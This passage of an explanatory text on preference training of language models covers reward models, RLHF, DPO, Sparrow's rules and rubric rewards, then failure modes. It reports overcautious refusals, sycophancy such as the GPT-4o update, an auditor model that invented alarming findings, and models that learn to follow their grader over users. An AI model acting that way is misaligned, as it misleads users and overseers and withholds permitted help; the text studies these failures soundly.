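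If two replies have the same score, they are equally likely to be preferred. A score gap of 1 gives the higher-scoring reply a 73 percent chance of being preferred, and a gap of 2 gives it an 88 percent chance.

The reward model is usually a copy of the instruction-tuned model with a new last layer, which outputs one number for the whole reply instead of a score for each possible next token. Developers train it to make the raters' actual choices probable. If y_w is the reply the rater chose and y_l the one the rater turned down, the loss is

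$$\mathcal{L}(r) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y_w,\,y_l)}\Big[\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)\Big]$$

Suppose the reward model scores a question to the nurse one point higher than advice. Each rater who chooses the question adds 0.31 to the loss, and each rater who chooses the advice adds 1.31. If 73 of 100 raters choose the question, a gap of about 1 gives the lowest average loss, so the gap reflects how far the raters agreed. The model's predictions depend only on the gaps between scores, so adding ten points to every reply to the nurse would not change them. OpenAI therefore shifted its scores so that the contractors' own example replies averaged zero.

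A single score doesn't show why raters disagree. If half of them firmly prefer a response that asks a question and the other half firmly prefer one that gives advice, the two responses get the same score, as they would if no rater had a preference.

OpenAI's reward models predicted 72.4 percent of choices by raters from the groups they had trained on and 69.6 percent by raters from other groups, which is about as well as another rater would. Bai and colleagues found that, on helpfulness data, raters preferred the higher-scoring reply about as often as the formula predicts from the gap in scores. But accuracy fell from 74 percent on replies from their earliest model to 67 percent on replies from their later, better models, because good replies are harder to tell apart.

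### Reinforcement learning and the KL penalty

In the last step the model writes a reply to a prompt, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm adjusts the parameters so that replies with better-than-expected scores become more probable and worse ones less so. OpenAI and Anthropic used an algorithm called PPO, which keeps each adjustment small. Repeated over many thousands of prompts, this process pursues the following aim:

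$$\max_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim P_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(P_\theta(\cdot \mid x)\,\big\|\,P_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

P_θ is the model in training and P_ref is the reference model, the instruction-tuned model it started as. The second term is the *KL penalty*. The KL divergence is the average, over replies sampled from the model in training, of the logarithm of the ratio between a reply's probability under P_θ and its probability under P_ref. The penalty is zero when the two models are identical and grows as they diverge, and β sets its weight. Developers need the penalty because the reward model was trained only on replies like the reference model's. When a reply is very different from those, a high score may reflect the reward model's mistakes rather than a better reply. The penalty also keeps the model from giving the same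 high-scoring answer to every prompt.

This problem has an exact solution. For one prompt, leaving x out of the notation, define

$$P^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,P_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}, \qquad Z = \sum_{y} P_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

Substituting this into the training aim and collecting the logarithms gives

$$\sum_y P_\theta(y)\left[r(y) - \beta \log \frac{P_\theta(y)}{P_{\text{ref}}(y)}\right] = \beta \log Z - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P_\theta \,\|\, P^*)$$

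The term β log Z does not depend on the trained model. The KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when P_θ equals P*, so P* is the optimal model. P* gives each reply its reference probability times exp(reward/β), divided by Z so that the probabilities sum to one.

### Three replies to the nurse

Suppose the reference model has only three replies to the nurse's message. It sympathizes 60 percent of the time, gives advice 30 percent of the time and asks a question 10 percent of the time. Raters followed the careers service's guideline, and the reward model scores these replies 0, 1 and 2 respectively. With β at 0.5, the calculation is as follows.

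| Reply | Reference probability | Reward | Multiplier | Product | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "That sounds exhausting." | 0.6 | 0 | 1.0 | 0.60 | 0.07 |
| "Try the course part-time before you resign." | 0.3 | 1 | 7.4 | 2.22 | 0.27 |
| "What has changed at work?" | 0.1 | 2 | 54.6 | 5.46 | 0.66 |

The question goes from the rarest reply to the most common. Always asking it would raise the average reward from 1.59 to 2, but it would also raise the penalty from 0.53 to 1.15, so the reward minus the penalty would fall from 1.06 to 0.85. The result depends heavily on β. At β = 1 the three probabilities are 0.28, 0.38 and 0.34, so advice is the most common reply even though the question has the highest reward. At β = 0.1 the model almost always asks the question.

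RLHF thus reweights replies that the reference model can already produce. If the reference model asked the question once in a thousand times instead of once in ten, with advice taking up the difference, the same rewards at β = 0.5 would raise it only to about 1.5 percent. A reply with zero probability would stay at zero whatever its reward. In practice, the algorithm can also reinforce only the replies that the model generates during training. Eight samples will include a one-in-ten reply 57 percent of the time, but a one-in-a-thousand reply less than 1 percent of the time. Training first on example dialogues in which advisers ask before giving advice is an easy way to make the question common enough to be sampled and reinforced.

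Some evidence suggests that models can often already produce useful replies, but not consistently. *VerIF* (2025) reports that two instruction-tuned models had a success rate more than 20 percent higher with 64 attempts at each prompt than with one on IFEval, a set of instructions that software can check. Reinforcement learning can make some of those occasional successes consistent.

Reweighting can still change the model's output substantially. A long reply contains hundreds of tokens, and many small changes in their probabilities can combine to make a sequence common even if the reference model would almost never have produced it. Bai and colleagues leave open whether RLHF teaches new skills or only narrows the model to some of its existing behavior. They found that for much of training the reward rose in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence, as one would expect from small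 changes around the starting model. They suggest that this regime may correspond to the narrowing.

### InstructGPT

OpenAI trained InstructGPT from GPT-3, a base model, in versions of up to 175 billion parameters. It used about 13,000 prompts with example replies for instruction tuning, 33,000 prompts for comparisons and 31,000 for reinforcement learning. Contractors ranked four to nine replies at a time, which is quicker than judging pairs separately because a ranking of nine replies contains 36 comparisons. The team kept all the comparisons from one prompt together in training, because the reward model overfitted after one pass over the data when they were shuffled into a single collection. All versions of InstructGPT used a reward model of 6 billion parameters, partly because training one with 175 billion could be unstable.

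Contractors preferred the largest InstructGPT to the GPT-3 base model 85 percent of the time, and 71 percent of the time when GPT-3 had example answers in its prompt. They even preferred the version with 1.3 billion parameters to the full-sized GPT-3. These figures combine the effects of instruction tuning and human feedback. The effect of feedback is clearer in a comparison with the 175-billion-parameter model after instruction tuning alone, which InstructGPT beat about 73 percent of the time. GPT-3 models tuned on FLAN and T0, two large collections of language tasks with instructions, were also compared with that 175-billion-parameter model. The FLAN version beat it only about 30 percent of the time and the T0 version about 27 percent. Customers mostly wanted open-ended writing and ideas, which such collections barely cover.

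Contractors found that InstructGPT kept to explicit limits, such as answering in two paragraphs or fewer, more often than GPT-3. When a task required it to use only the supplied text, InstructGPT made up information 21 percent of the time, compared with 41 percent for GPT-3. Raters who had produced none of the training data liked it about as much as those who had. These results are strong evidence that preference training helps a model fulfill requests, but much weaker evidence that it helps a model hold a conversation, because only 8.4 percent of the prompts in the comparison data were chat.

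### Anthropic's helpful and harmless assistant

At Anthropic, Bai and colleagues collected roughly 118,000 comparisons for helpfulness and 44,000 for harmlessness, mostly on models of 52 billion parameters. The comparisons came from conversations, with about four in each. They trained their starting model to behave as it would with a set of example conversations in its prompt, rather than instruction-tuning it on human-written examples. For about five weeks, they retrained the assistant roughly once a week and had crowdworkers compare the new version's replies. In a controlled test, a model trained on a mixture of early and later comparisons beat one trained on the same number of early comparisons alone. Fresh comparisons help because raters can judge the kind of reply the model now gives.

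Crowdworkers preferred the final assistant to professional writers in the same role about 57 percent of the time, though the team warns against treating this as a measure of real-world performance.

An earlier version recommended therapy or professional help to users who expressed any displeasure. This would have ruined the careers assistant, since the nurse's message begins with displeasure. The fault came from how the team had collected the harmlessness data. Workers tried to provoke the model and chose the *more* harmful reply at each turn to make the conversation go as badly as possible. The comparisons contained plenty of replies to avoid but few skillful ways to handle a difficult message, and the model could easily score well with a stock refusal or referral. Training on a larger share of helpfulness prompts partly fixed this. For a rule like "challenge gently", raters need to see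 good challenges as well as harsh ones, or the model may learn never to challenge.

The exact solution describes real training only loosely. The assistant's KL penalty had a weight β of 0.001, and the divergence typically stayed below 100, so the penalty usually subtracted less than 0.1 from the reward. At the exact optimum for that weight, if one reply scored a point higher than another, its probability relative to the other's would grow by a factor of e^1,000. Training stopped far short of this. The formula gives the direction in which RLHF pushes the probabilities, but in practice the length of training can matter more than β in how far they move.

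### Sparrow and its 23 rules

DeepMind's Sparrow is the closest early match to a model with stated conversational objectives. In *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements*, Glaese, McAleese and colleagues (2022) divided good conduct into 23 short rules and asked raters about them one at a time. Some rules prohibited harmful behavior, such as making threats. Others would suit the careers service: staying on topic, avoiding repetition, giving no financial advice, and drawing only conclusions about the user that the conversation supports.

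The team collected two kinds of human judgment on Sparrow, a 70-billion-parameter model. Raters gave preference judgments by choosing the best of several ways to continue a conversation. In a second task, they received one rule, tried to talk Sparrow into breaking it, and then recorded whether it had. The team trained a single rule model on all 14,576 conversations from this second task. Given a conversation and the wording of a rule, the rule model estimated the probability that Sparrow had followed the rule.

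To test whether separate rules were worthwhile, Glaese and colleagues collected 1,078 conversations in which raters tried to provoke either a breach of one specific rule or harm in general. Other raters then judged all the conversations again. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.37 on the general question of whether the model had said anything harmful, and 0.53 when the team combined the answers about specific harms into one verdict. Specific rules also made the judgments easier to learn. Given a conversation with a breach and one without, the rule model ranked them correctly 85 percent of the time, compared with 77 percent for a classifier trained on a single "unsafe" label. With half the data, the rule model was right 81 percent of the time. The general question was still useful, since at least 19 conversations revealed harms that no specific rule covered.

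The reward for a reply s after a conversation c combined both kinds of judgment:

$$R(s \mid c) = \tilde{R}_{\text{pref}}(s \mid c) + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \tilde{R}_{\text{rule}_i}(s \mid c) - \text{penalties for length and bad format}$$

The tildes mark preference and rule scores that the team rescaled to comparable ranges before adding them. Training on preferences alone made replies much more popular but also made the model break more rules. Adding the rule scores reduced the rule-breaking while keeping most of the popularity. The final system also picked the best of eight candidate replies. When people tried to make it break a particular rule, it did so in 8 percent of conversations.

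Training did not improve compliance with the rules against medical advice, legal advice, stereotypes, insults and subtle slights. The team had collected less data on these, and many of the people choosing between replies had never seen the rules, so these raters may have unknowingly favoured replies that broke them. Another weakness is averaging the probabilities that Sparrow followed each rule. If it certainly followed 22 rules and has a 1 percent chance of having followed the last, the plain average drops by only 4 percent. The geometric mean, which the team used to choose among the eight candidates, drops by 18 percent. A careers service that regards "ask before advising" as essential would do better with something closer to the geometric mean, or a minimum score for that rule.

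### DPO: training on the comparisons directly

Running RLHF means keeping several large models in memory and generating new replies throughout training. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to avoid most of this by solving the formula for the optimum backward. If P* is the best model for a reward r, then the reward must be

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{P^*(y \mid x)}{P_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

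The three-reply example confirms it. For the question, half the logarithm of 0.66/0.1 is 0.94, and for sympathy, half the logarithm of 0.07/0.6 is about −1.06. The difference is 2, the original gap in reward. The term with Z is the same for every reply to a prompt, so it cancels in a comparison. A trained model's probabilities therefore already contain a reward model, and developers can put them straight into the Bradley-Terry loss:

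$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{P_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{P_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{P_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{P_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)\right]$$

At the start of training, both ratios are one and the loss is 0.69, the same as for guessing at random between the two replies. Training raises the probability of the chosen reply relative to the rejected one, with larger updates for pairs the model still ranks wrongly. Rafailov and colleagues found that without this weighting the model could stop producing sensible text.

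On summaries of forum posts, GPT-4 preferred the DPO model's version to a human-written one about 61 percent of the time, compared with 57 percent for PPO. People who compared the two models' summaries directly chose DPO's 58 percent of the time. The dialogue test provides weaker evidence. It used only single-turn exchanges from Anthropic's data and a model with 2.8 billion parameters. The only PPO model available for comparison did no better than the base model, so the team substituted the best of 128 sampled replies. DPO matched or beat this substitute with a small fraction of the computation per answer.

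DPO learns from a fixed set of preference pairs, so it gets no feedback on the new replies the model writes as it changes. Tülu 3's developers reduced this problem by building about a million pairs with replies from the open model they were training. Even so, Lambert thinks reinforcement learning tends to give better results, though it is much harder to run.

### AI raters, rubrics and checks by program

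Human comparisons are no longer the main source of feedback in most published training recipes. According to Lambert, a comparison now costs a dollar or more from a person and less than a cent from a language model. At those prices, a collection the size of Anthropic's would cost at least $162,000 from people and under $1,620 from a model. The best-known method for collecting comparisons from a model is Constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022. The company writes a list of principles. A model then receives a conversation, two replies and some of the principles, and picks the reply that fits the principles better. The rest of the RLHF process stays the same.

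Human raters disagree a lot, but their errors partly cancel out over many comparisons. A language model rates more consistently, so it also repeats the same errors. If it mistakes warmth for gentleness, it will do so in every comparison, and more data will not help. Lambert recommends that newcomers start with AI feedback and expects larger projects to add human data later.

For goals without a single right answer, developers increasingly replace "which is better?" with a *rubric*, a list of criteria for one prompt. A language model usually writes the rubric and another checks a reply against it. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) gives the usual reward as a weighted sum:

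$$r(x,y) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k\, s(c_k, x, y)$$

Here s is the score of reply y on criterion c_k, and w_k is that criterion's weight. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) sorts criteria into essential, important and optional ones, and adds a category for common mistakes. In effect, this is Sparrow's method, except that the rules are written for each prompt and a machine judges the replies.

A rubric for the nurse might give five points for asking before advising, three for a kind tone and two for staying within two sentences. A kind, short reply that only gives advice would then earn five points, the same as a cold, lengthy one that asks first. *Rubrics to Tokens* (2026) describes a stricter rule that counts a reply as correct only if it meets every criterion, so a kind tone could not make up for failing to ask. But if none of the model's attempts meets every criterion, they all score zero and the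 model learns nothing from that prompt. It makes sense to start with partial credit and tighten the rule once replies that meet every criterion are reasonably common.

The training can be cheap. *Autorubric* (2026) trained a model of 4 billion parameters on prompts from a set of 402, each with seven or eight expert-chosen criteria. Gemini 3 Flash scored the responses for about $12. The average score rose from 0.774 in the first pass through the data to 0.825 in the third, then fell in the next two. On IFEval, which was not part of the training, scores held steady or improved for eight of nine types of instruction, with the largest gain, 4.5 percentage points, on punctuation. These modest gains from a small run suggest that training on criteria judged by a model can carry over to rules checked by a program.

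Developers don't need a judge when a program can check the reply. For example, they can give a reward when code confirms that a reply has at most two sentences. Programs can also create comparisons for DPO. For example, a developer can ask a model for a poem about a goldfish in which every sentence begins with "g", ask again without that condition, and label the first poem as the better answer to the full request.

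Models learn the specific constraints they are trained on more readily than they learn to follow constraints in general. *Bootstrapping Exploration with Group-Level Natural Language Feedback in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) counts 25 types of instruction in IFEval and 58 constraints in the newer IFBench. *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (2025), which introduced IFBench, found that most models had overfitted to a small set of familiar constraints, and that even targeted training did not make the new test easy. It also points out that many of the constraints real users set have no simple check. A response can also pass a check and still be poor, as when a model asked for at most two sentences replies only "Okay." *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (2026) reports that models trained this way tend to satisfy the stated constraints but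 give low-quality responses.

Developers therefore combine these methods. After instruction tuning and DPO, Tülu 3 was trained on about 10,000 prompts with checkable answers. The last stage of DeepSeek-R1's training combined rewards for correct reasoning with scores from preference-based reward models. In several 2026 recipes, developers use reinforcement learning to train separate specialist models, then train a final model to match all of them. For the careers assistant, a program could check the sentence limit, and a rubric could assess whether the assistant asks first. Human comparisons would be most useful for gentle challenges, where an AI judge's consistent mistakes would be hardest to notice.

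### One reply at a time

In InstructGPT's reinforcement learning, each episode consisted of a prompt, one reply from the model and a score. The prompt could contain an earlier conversation, but the reply didn't affect the next prompt, which came from a fixed dataset. Lambert describes this as the standard setup for RLHF. DPO has the same limit because it compares two replies to the same conversation history.

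Sparrow's training was more like a conversation, with the model playing both the user and the assistant for up to 12 messages. Its earlier messages became the context for later ones, but each message was still a separate episode with a separate reward, so a question received no extra reward for drawing out a useful answer. Glaese and colleagues say they also rewarded Sparrow's web searches "myopically", meaning the score for a search query did not depend on the final answer it led to.

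The training accounts for a reply's later effects only if the rater does. In the example, "What has changed at work?" scored 2 because the careers service had told raters to value questions. Without that guideline, raters might well find the advice more helpful, since it offers the nurse something at once. If they reversed the scores, giving the advice 2 and the question 1, the same training at β = 0.5 would raise the probability of the advice from 30 to 92 percent and cut that of the question from 10 to 4 percent. The training would not correct this, even if nurses who were asked the question first went on to make better plans.

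## Where preferences over single replies pull away from the objective

If raters prefer advice to questions, RLHF can work as designed and still train the careers assistant to stop asking questions. Lambert and Calandra (2023) call this problem *objective mismatch* in *The Alignment Ceiling*. Developers fit a reward model to predict raters' choices, train the dialogue model to raise the score the reward model gives it, and then evaluate the assistant by a different measure. The procedure doesn't guarantee that improvement at one of these steps will carry over to the others.

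### How a rising score can hide a lost objective

The table extends the nurse example with the reversed scores of 2 for advice, 1 for the question and 0 for sympathy. The last column keeps the careers service's own scale, which gives the question 2 and advice 1.

| Weight β of the KL penalty | Sympathy | Advice | Question | Average reward | Average on the service's scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
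| Before training | 60.0% | 30.0% | 10.0% | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| 2.9 | 44.8% | 44.7% | 10.5% | 1.00 | 0.66 |
| 1 | 19.4% | 71.8% | 8.8% | 1.52 | 0.89 |
| 0.5 | 3.4% | 92.4% | 4.2% | 1.89 | 1.01 |

Both averages improve from top to bottom. Even the service's own average doubles, because advice replaces sympathy, which scores zero on both scales. The assistant has almost stopped asking questions, but a developer would notice this only by counting them.

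The question also becomes slightly more common before it declines. To see why, let s(y) be 1 if a reply has some trait and 0 if it doesn't, and write λ for 1/β, so that a larger λ means stronger optimization. Differentiating the optimum formula from the previous section gives

$$\frac{d}{d\lambda}\,\mathbb{E}[s] = \operatorname{Cov}(s, r)$$

Training makes a trait more common when replies that have it earn more than the average reward, and less common when they earn less. The question earns a reward of 1, so the covariance between asking it and reward is its probability times (1 − average reward). Its probability rises while the average is below 1 and falls once the average passes 1. Training can therefore remove a question that raters don't dislike, if they like another reply more.

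*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) uses reinforcement learning on small language models to test how traits spread when they correlate with reward. It applies the Price equation, a formula from evolutionary biology for how selection changes the average level of a trait. Reward depended on a hidden measure of quality, and the researchers varied how common a trait was and how strongly it correlated with that quality. Traits spread when they correlated positively with quality and declined when they correlated negatively, and the equation tracked both changes closely. A trait absent from all the replies could not spread, however strongly it would have correlated with reward. Length, flattery and answering at once can all spread by correlating with reward, even if no rater wants them for their own sake.

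Lambert and Calandra criticize the common assumption that a rising reward means the model is improving. Teams training large models often spend extra computation searching for a stable run in which the reward keeps rising, which makes a mismatch between reward and actual quality more likely. Their example is a Llama 2 chat model that refused to explain how to "kill" a Linux process, apparently because of the word. They recommend comparing the reward with separate evaluations throughout training. DPO removes one source of mismatch, because the trained model also serves as the reward model, but it still learns from the same comparisons. Their paper is an argument and a review of other work, so it doesn't measure how often these problems occur.

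### Fewer questions, and at the wrong moments

*Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations* (Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues, 2023) directly tested the effect on questions. It studied *grounding acts*, which check or build shared understanding. A clarifying question checks what the other person meant, a follow-up question asks for more, and an acknowledgment such as "I see" signals understanding. Putting "O.K." in front of a question is an easy way to tell the two kinds apart. A follow-up sounds natural, as in "O.K., are you happy about the new job?", while a clarification sounds odd, as in "O.K., do you mean the head girl?"

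The team took 100 conversations from each of three collections: emotional support, English lessons, and attempts to persuade someone to donate to charity. At each of the expert's turns, they gave a model the human conversation so far and had it write the next message. GPT-4 then labeled the grounding acts in the human and model versions. Because both versions followed the same history, the team could compare how often each act appeared and whether it appeared at the same points. They measured the latter with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement.

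On average, the models' messages were 77.5 percent less likely than human messages to contain a grounding act. In the support conversations, people asked a follow-up question in 27.9 percent of messages and GPT-3.5 in 10.8 percent. GPT-3.5 never asked a clarifying question there, though people did so in only 3.1 percent of messages. An OpenAI model trained by an older procedure asked follow-up questions about as often as people, which suggests that something in the newer training caused the drop.

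OpenAI had not published that training, so the team repeated the usual steps on an open model, Mistral 7B. They instruction-tuned it on UltraChat, a set of example dialogues, and saved ten versions during training. They then took the version that agreed best with people, trained it further with DPO on UltraFeedback, a synthetic set of preference comparisons, and saved ten more. Agreement showed no clear trend during instruction tuning, but it fell during DPO. The correlation between agreement and the amount of DPO training was −0.70 for follow-ups, −0.78 for clarifications and −0.89 for acknowledgments.

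| Grounding act | People's rate | Rate after instruction tuning | Rate after DPO | Agreement after instruction tuning | Agreement after DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow-up question | 27.9% | 20.0% | 16.0% | 0.18 | 0.15 |
| Acknowledgment | 12.9% | 12.1% | 19.1% | 0.27 | 0.19 |
| Clarifying question | 3.1% | 0.5% | 0.9% | 0.12 | 0.10 |

In this experiment, preference training made only follow-ups rarer. Acknowledgments rose well above the human rate, and clarifications roughly doubled from almost nothing. These results complicate the usual summary that preference training makes models ask less, as well as Shaikh and colleagues' own statement that grounding acts decreased whatever the model or method. Agreement with humans on timing still got worse for all three acts, and an "I see" at the wrong moment does not show understanding.

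These differences are less certain than the correlations suggest. A correlation of −0.89 means that agreement fell steadily, but it does not measure how far, and the uncertainty ranges for the two models' agreement scores overlap for every act. Starting DPO from the best of ten versions also made some decline likely, because part of that version's lead was probably luck, but luck would explain one drop at the start better than a steady decline. The team also found that agreement was 39 percent lower after PPO and 42.5 percent lower after DPO in Llama 7B models that other researchers had trained on real human feedback, so the synthetic comparisons cannot be the whole explanation.

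A likely cause is that questions appeared in 13.8 percent of UltraFeedback's preferred responses and 18.4 percent of its rejected ones. A response with a question was therefore preferred about 43 percent of the time, which corresponds to a reward gap of about 0.29 in the Bradley-Terry model. This gap is small, but at the exact optimum it would reduce the relative probability of a question to 56 percent of its starting value with β at 0.5, and to 6 percent with β at 0.1. Mistral's follow-ups fell much less, presumably because training stopped early and because many questions in such data are not the reason a response was rejected.

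Shaikh and colleagues also tried to fix the problem with a prompt that told GPT-3.5 to clarify when necessary, ask follow-ups and acknowledge feelings. Follow-ups rose from 10.8 to 42.3 percent of messages, one and a half times the human rate, but their timing improved much less. The model's agreement with people on when to ask them rose from 0.12 to 0.26. The team calls the gain in agreement minimal, which seems too harsh for follow-ups, since two people reached only 0.36 on the same task. Clarifying questions stayed rare, and their timing was slightly worse than chance.

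All of these models are old now. *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding* (Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues, 2025) later examined logs of real use and found models three times less likely than people to ask for clarification and sixteen times less likely to make follow-up requests. Those logs also predate the models of late 2026, so the numbers may no longer hold. But the cause would remain wherever raters judge a single reply, because they see that a question takes the user's time but never see the answer the user would have given. Shaikh and colleagues suggested training reward models on several turns of interaction, and CollabLLM later scored replies by simulating the turns that follow them.

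### Reward over-optimization

So far we have assumed that the reward model represents the raters correctly. In practice it makes mistakes, and optimizing against it tends to produce replies that it scores too highly. *Reward over-optimization* is the point in training where the reward model's score keeps rising but the quality it is supposed to measure starts to fall.

Measuring this with people would take an enormous number of judgments. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a large "gold" reward model in place of people. It labeled comparisons, and the team trained smaller reward models on those labels. They then optimized a language model against a smaller reward model and had the gold model score the results. With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, the gold score under reinforcement learning followed

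$$R_{\text{gold}}(d) = d\,(a - b \log d)$$

where a and b are positive numbers fitted to the data. At first the score rises with d. It peaks at d = e^{a/b − 1} and then falls, while the smaller model's score keeps rising. Larger reward models and more comparisons improved the best gold score. The KL penalty helped less than its role in the formula suggests. It worked much like stopping early, and at a given distance from the starting model it gave no better gold score.

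A developer can detect over-optimization by collecting fresh judgments during training and checking when those judgments stop improving as the reward rises. Lambert and Calandra list several fixes, which they describe as partial, including averaging the parameters of several reward models and using a group of reward models instead of one. Reward models trained on the same comparisons learn the same rater biases, so if the raters liked flattery, the whole group will score a flattering reply highly.

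The same problem can also arise when a language model is the judge. In *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, Rosu and Wang (2026) trained Claude Haiku 4.5 to question other models over several turns and uncover behaviors planted in their system prompts. When they first rewarded the auditor for how concerning its findings were, it learned to manufacture alarming ones. When they switched to a yes-or-no reward for finding the planted behavior, it learned to state conclusions it had not established.

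It worked better to have the judge compare two investigations of the same target instead of scoring one alone, and to fill half of each training batch with cases meant to keep false alarms down. The auditor's score for audit quality reached 72.7, compared with 68.0 for the larger Claude Opus 4.6, and its score for avoiding false positives stayed at 99.6. Keeping that second score high required including targets with nothing to find. The same idea could apply to a careers service. If every training conversation contains a dubious assumption to challenge, the assistant may learn to invent one, so some training users should have sound plans.

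### Longer replies

Length is the easiest of these unwanted traits to see. Thorough answers are often longer than careless ones, so raters who reward thoroughness also reward length, and a model can add words more easily than substance. Singhal, Goyal and colleagues (2023) found in *A Long Way to Go* that much of the gain in reward came from longer outputs in the settings they studied. When they replaced the reward model with a reward for length alone, they reproduced most of the improvement that RLHF had brought over instruction tuning, as measured by their evaluations. Preference training probably taught those models mostly to write longer answers, and the evaluations probably favored length too.

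*Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) tested the second possibility on a benchmark where a language model compares each system's answers with those of a baseline. One GPT-4 model won 22.9 percent of comparisons when told to be concise and 64.3 percent when told to be verbose. The team fitted a statistical model to estimate what the judge would have preferred if both answers had been equally long. This adjustment narrowed the range to 41.9 to 51.6 percent and brought the benchmark's rankings closer to those from human votes.

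This corrects the evaluation but leaves the model unchanged. During training, developers can subtract a length penalty from the reward, as DeepMind did for Sparrow, but a penalty that suits most replies will be wrong for some. The careers service's two-sentence limit avoids this problem because a program can enforce it. The service still has to keep length from affecting its other scores. If a judge rates two paragraphs as kinder than two sentences, the gentleness scores will work against the limit by favouring replies that exceed it.

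### Agreement and flattery

*Sycophancy* is the tendency of a model to tell people what they want to hear rather than what is true or good for them. It harms the careers assistant more than length does, because part of the assistant's job is to challenge the nurse's assumptions.

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, traced sycophancy partly to preference data. In a public collection of human comparisons, agreement with the user's stated views was among the best predictors of which reply people chose. The team then tested a reward model used for Claude 2 on questions in which the user stated a misconception. It scored a sycophantic reply above a plain correction 95 percent of the time. Corrections that also explained the error did much better, but on the hardest misconceptions the sycophantic reply still scored higher almost half the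 time. Selecting replies more strongly by this reward model's scores increased some forms of sycophancy and reduced others.

More recent work looks at approval instead of factual agreement. *What RLHF Actually Recruits* describes a Stanford study in *Science* that tested 11 models for *social sycophancy*, which means affirming users' actions and self-image. The models affirmed users' actions roughly 50 percent more often than people did. In experiments, participants who discussed a personal conflict with a sycophantic model became surer that they were right and less willing to make amends. They also rated its replies as better and were more willing to use it again. Training the next model on these participants' preferences would have reinforced the sycophancy.

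OpenAI describes a similar case in its posts *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* and *Expanding on What We Missed with Sycophancy*. It reports that a GPT-4o update released on April 25, 2025 made the model flatter users, validate doubts, fuel anger and urge impulsive actions. The update combined several changes that each looked beneficial alone, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

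The covariance formula gives a simple reading of this. If r is the main reward and u is the reward from users' ratings, added with weight w, a trait s spreads according to

$$\operatorname{Cov}(s,\, r + w u) = \operatorname{Cov}(s, r) + w \operatorname{Cov}(s, u)$$

Suppose the main reward discourages sycophancy but users' ratings favor it. If the ratings are given enough weight, sycophancy starts to grow even though the main reward has not changed. OpenAI did not publish its weights, so this is only a possible explanation of the failure.

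OpenAI's tests had not caught the problem. Its offline evaluations and a trial with a small number of users both looked good. Some expert testers had said that the model felt slightly off, but none of the evaluations that decided the release measured sycophancy. OpenAI released the model because of the positive results and later called that the wrong decision. It changed the system prompt on April 27 to limit the harm and began restoring the earlier version the next day. It also said it would add sycophancy evaluations and let concerns about behavior block a release. The rollback worked because the earlier model still existed, but a rollback doesn't remove any sycophancy the earlier version already had.

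*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) describes agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 that searched the literature, proposed training methods and tested them in runs of about 30 minutes on a single processor. The agents worked on ten failures, including sycophancy, one at a time. Their best methods significantly reduced the failures, largely preserved general ability, and carried over to multi-turn tests and to models up to 4.7 times larger. These methods also outperformed those of 28 experienced researchers who had up to eight hours each. The results are encouraging for faults that already have a benchmark. But a benchmark for false factual claims would not show whether an assistant praises every career plan it hears, a fault that an audit of a career-reflection agent later found with real users.

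### Models that follow their grader

In all these failures, training made a particular habit more common because the habit scored well. A model could also learn the more general strategy of working out what the grader wants and doing it. Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, distinguishes this *reward-seeking* from *reward hacking*, in which a model takes unintended actions that earn high reward. A game-playing program that drives its boat in circles to collect points is reward hacking, even without any concept of reward. A coding model that declines to fake a test result because a grader would probably notice is reward-seeking, even though its behavior is what the developers wanted.

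Observing ordinary behavior therefore cannot reveal reward-seeking as long as the grader and the developers want the same thing. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, get around this by changing what the model believes. They fine-tune one copy of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles, which describe a grader that rewards one coding style and users who prefer the opposite. A second copy trains on documents with the preferences reversed. Let p be how often the first copy uses the style that the grader likes according to its documents, and q how often the second copy uses that same style, which the grader dislikes according to the reversed documents. The measure is the difference between the two log-odds:

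$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} - \log\frac{q}{1-q}$$

A positive value means the model's style follows the grader. Naming both parties in the documents matters because, in early trials that described only one party's taste, models attributed the same taste to the others. The team also checked the method on models they had deliberately trained to please the grader, the user or OpenAI's leadership. The method usually identified the right party, though the model trained to please users still favored the grader in three of four evaluations.

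They then applied it to four versions of OpenAI's o3, saved during a reinforcement learning run that aimed to improve capabilities and included no safety training. Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, later versions followed the grader more often, whether it conflicted with users, OpenAI's leadership or a fictional EU law. Their choices changed comparatively little in conflicts that did not involve the grader. The increase was clear in two of the four main evaluations, and results were mixed in the other two.

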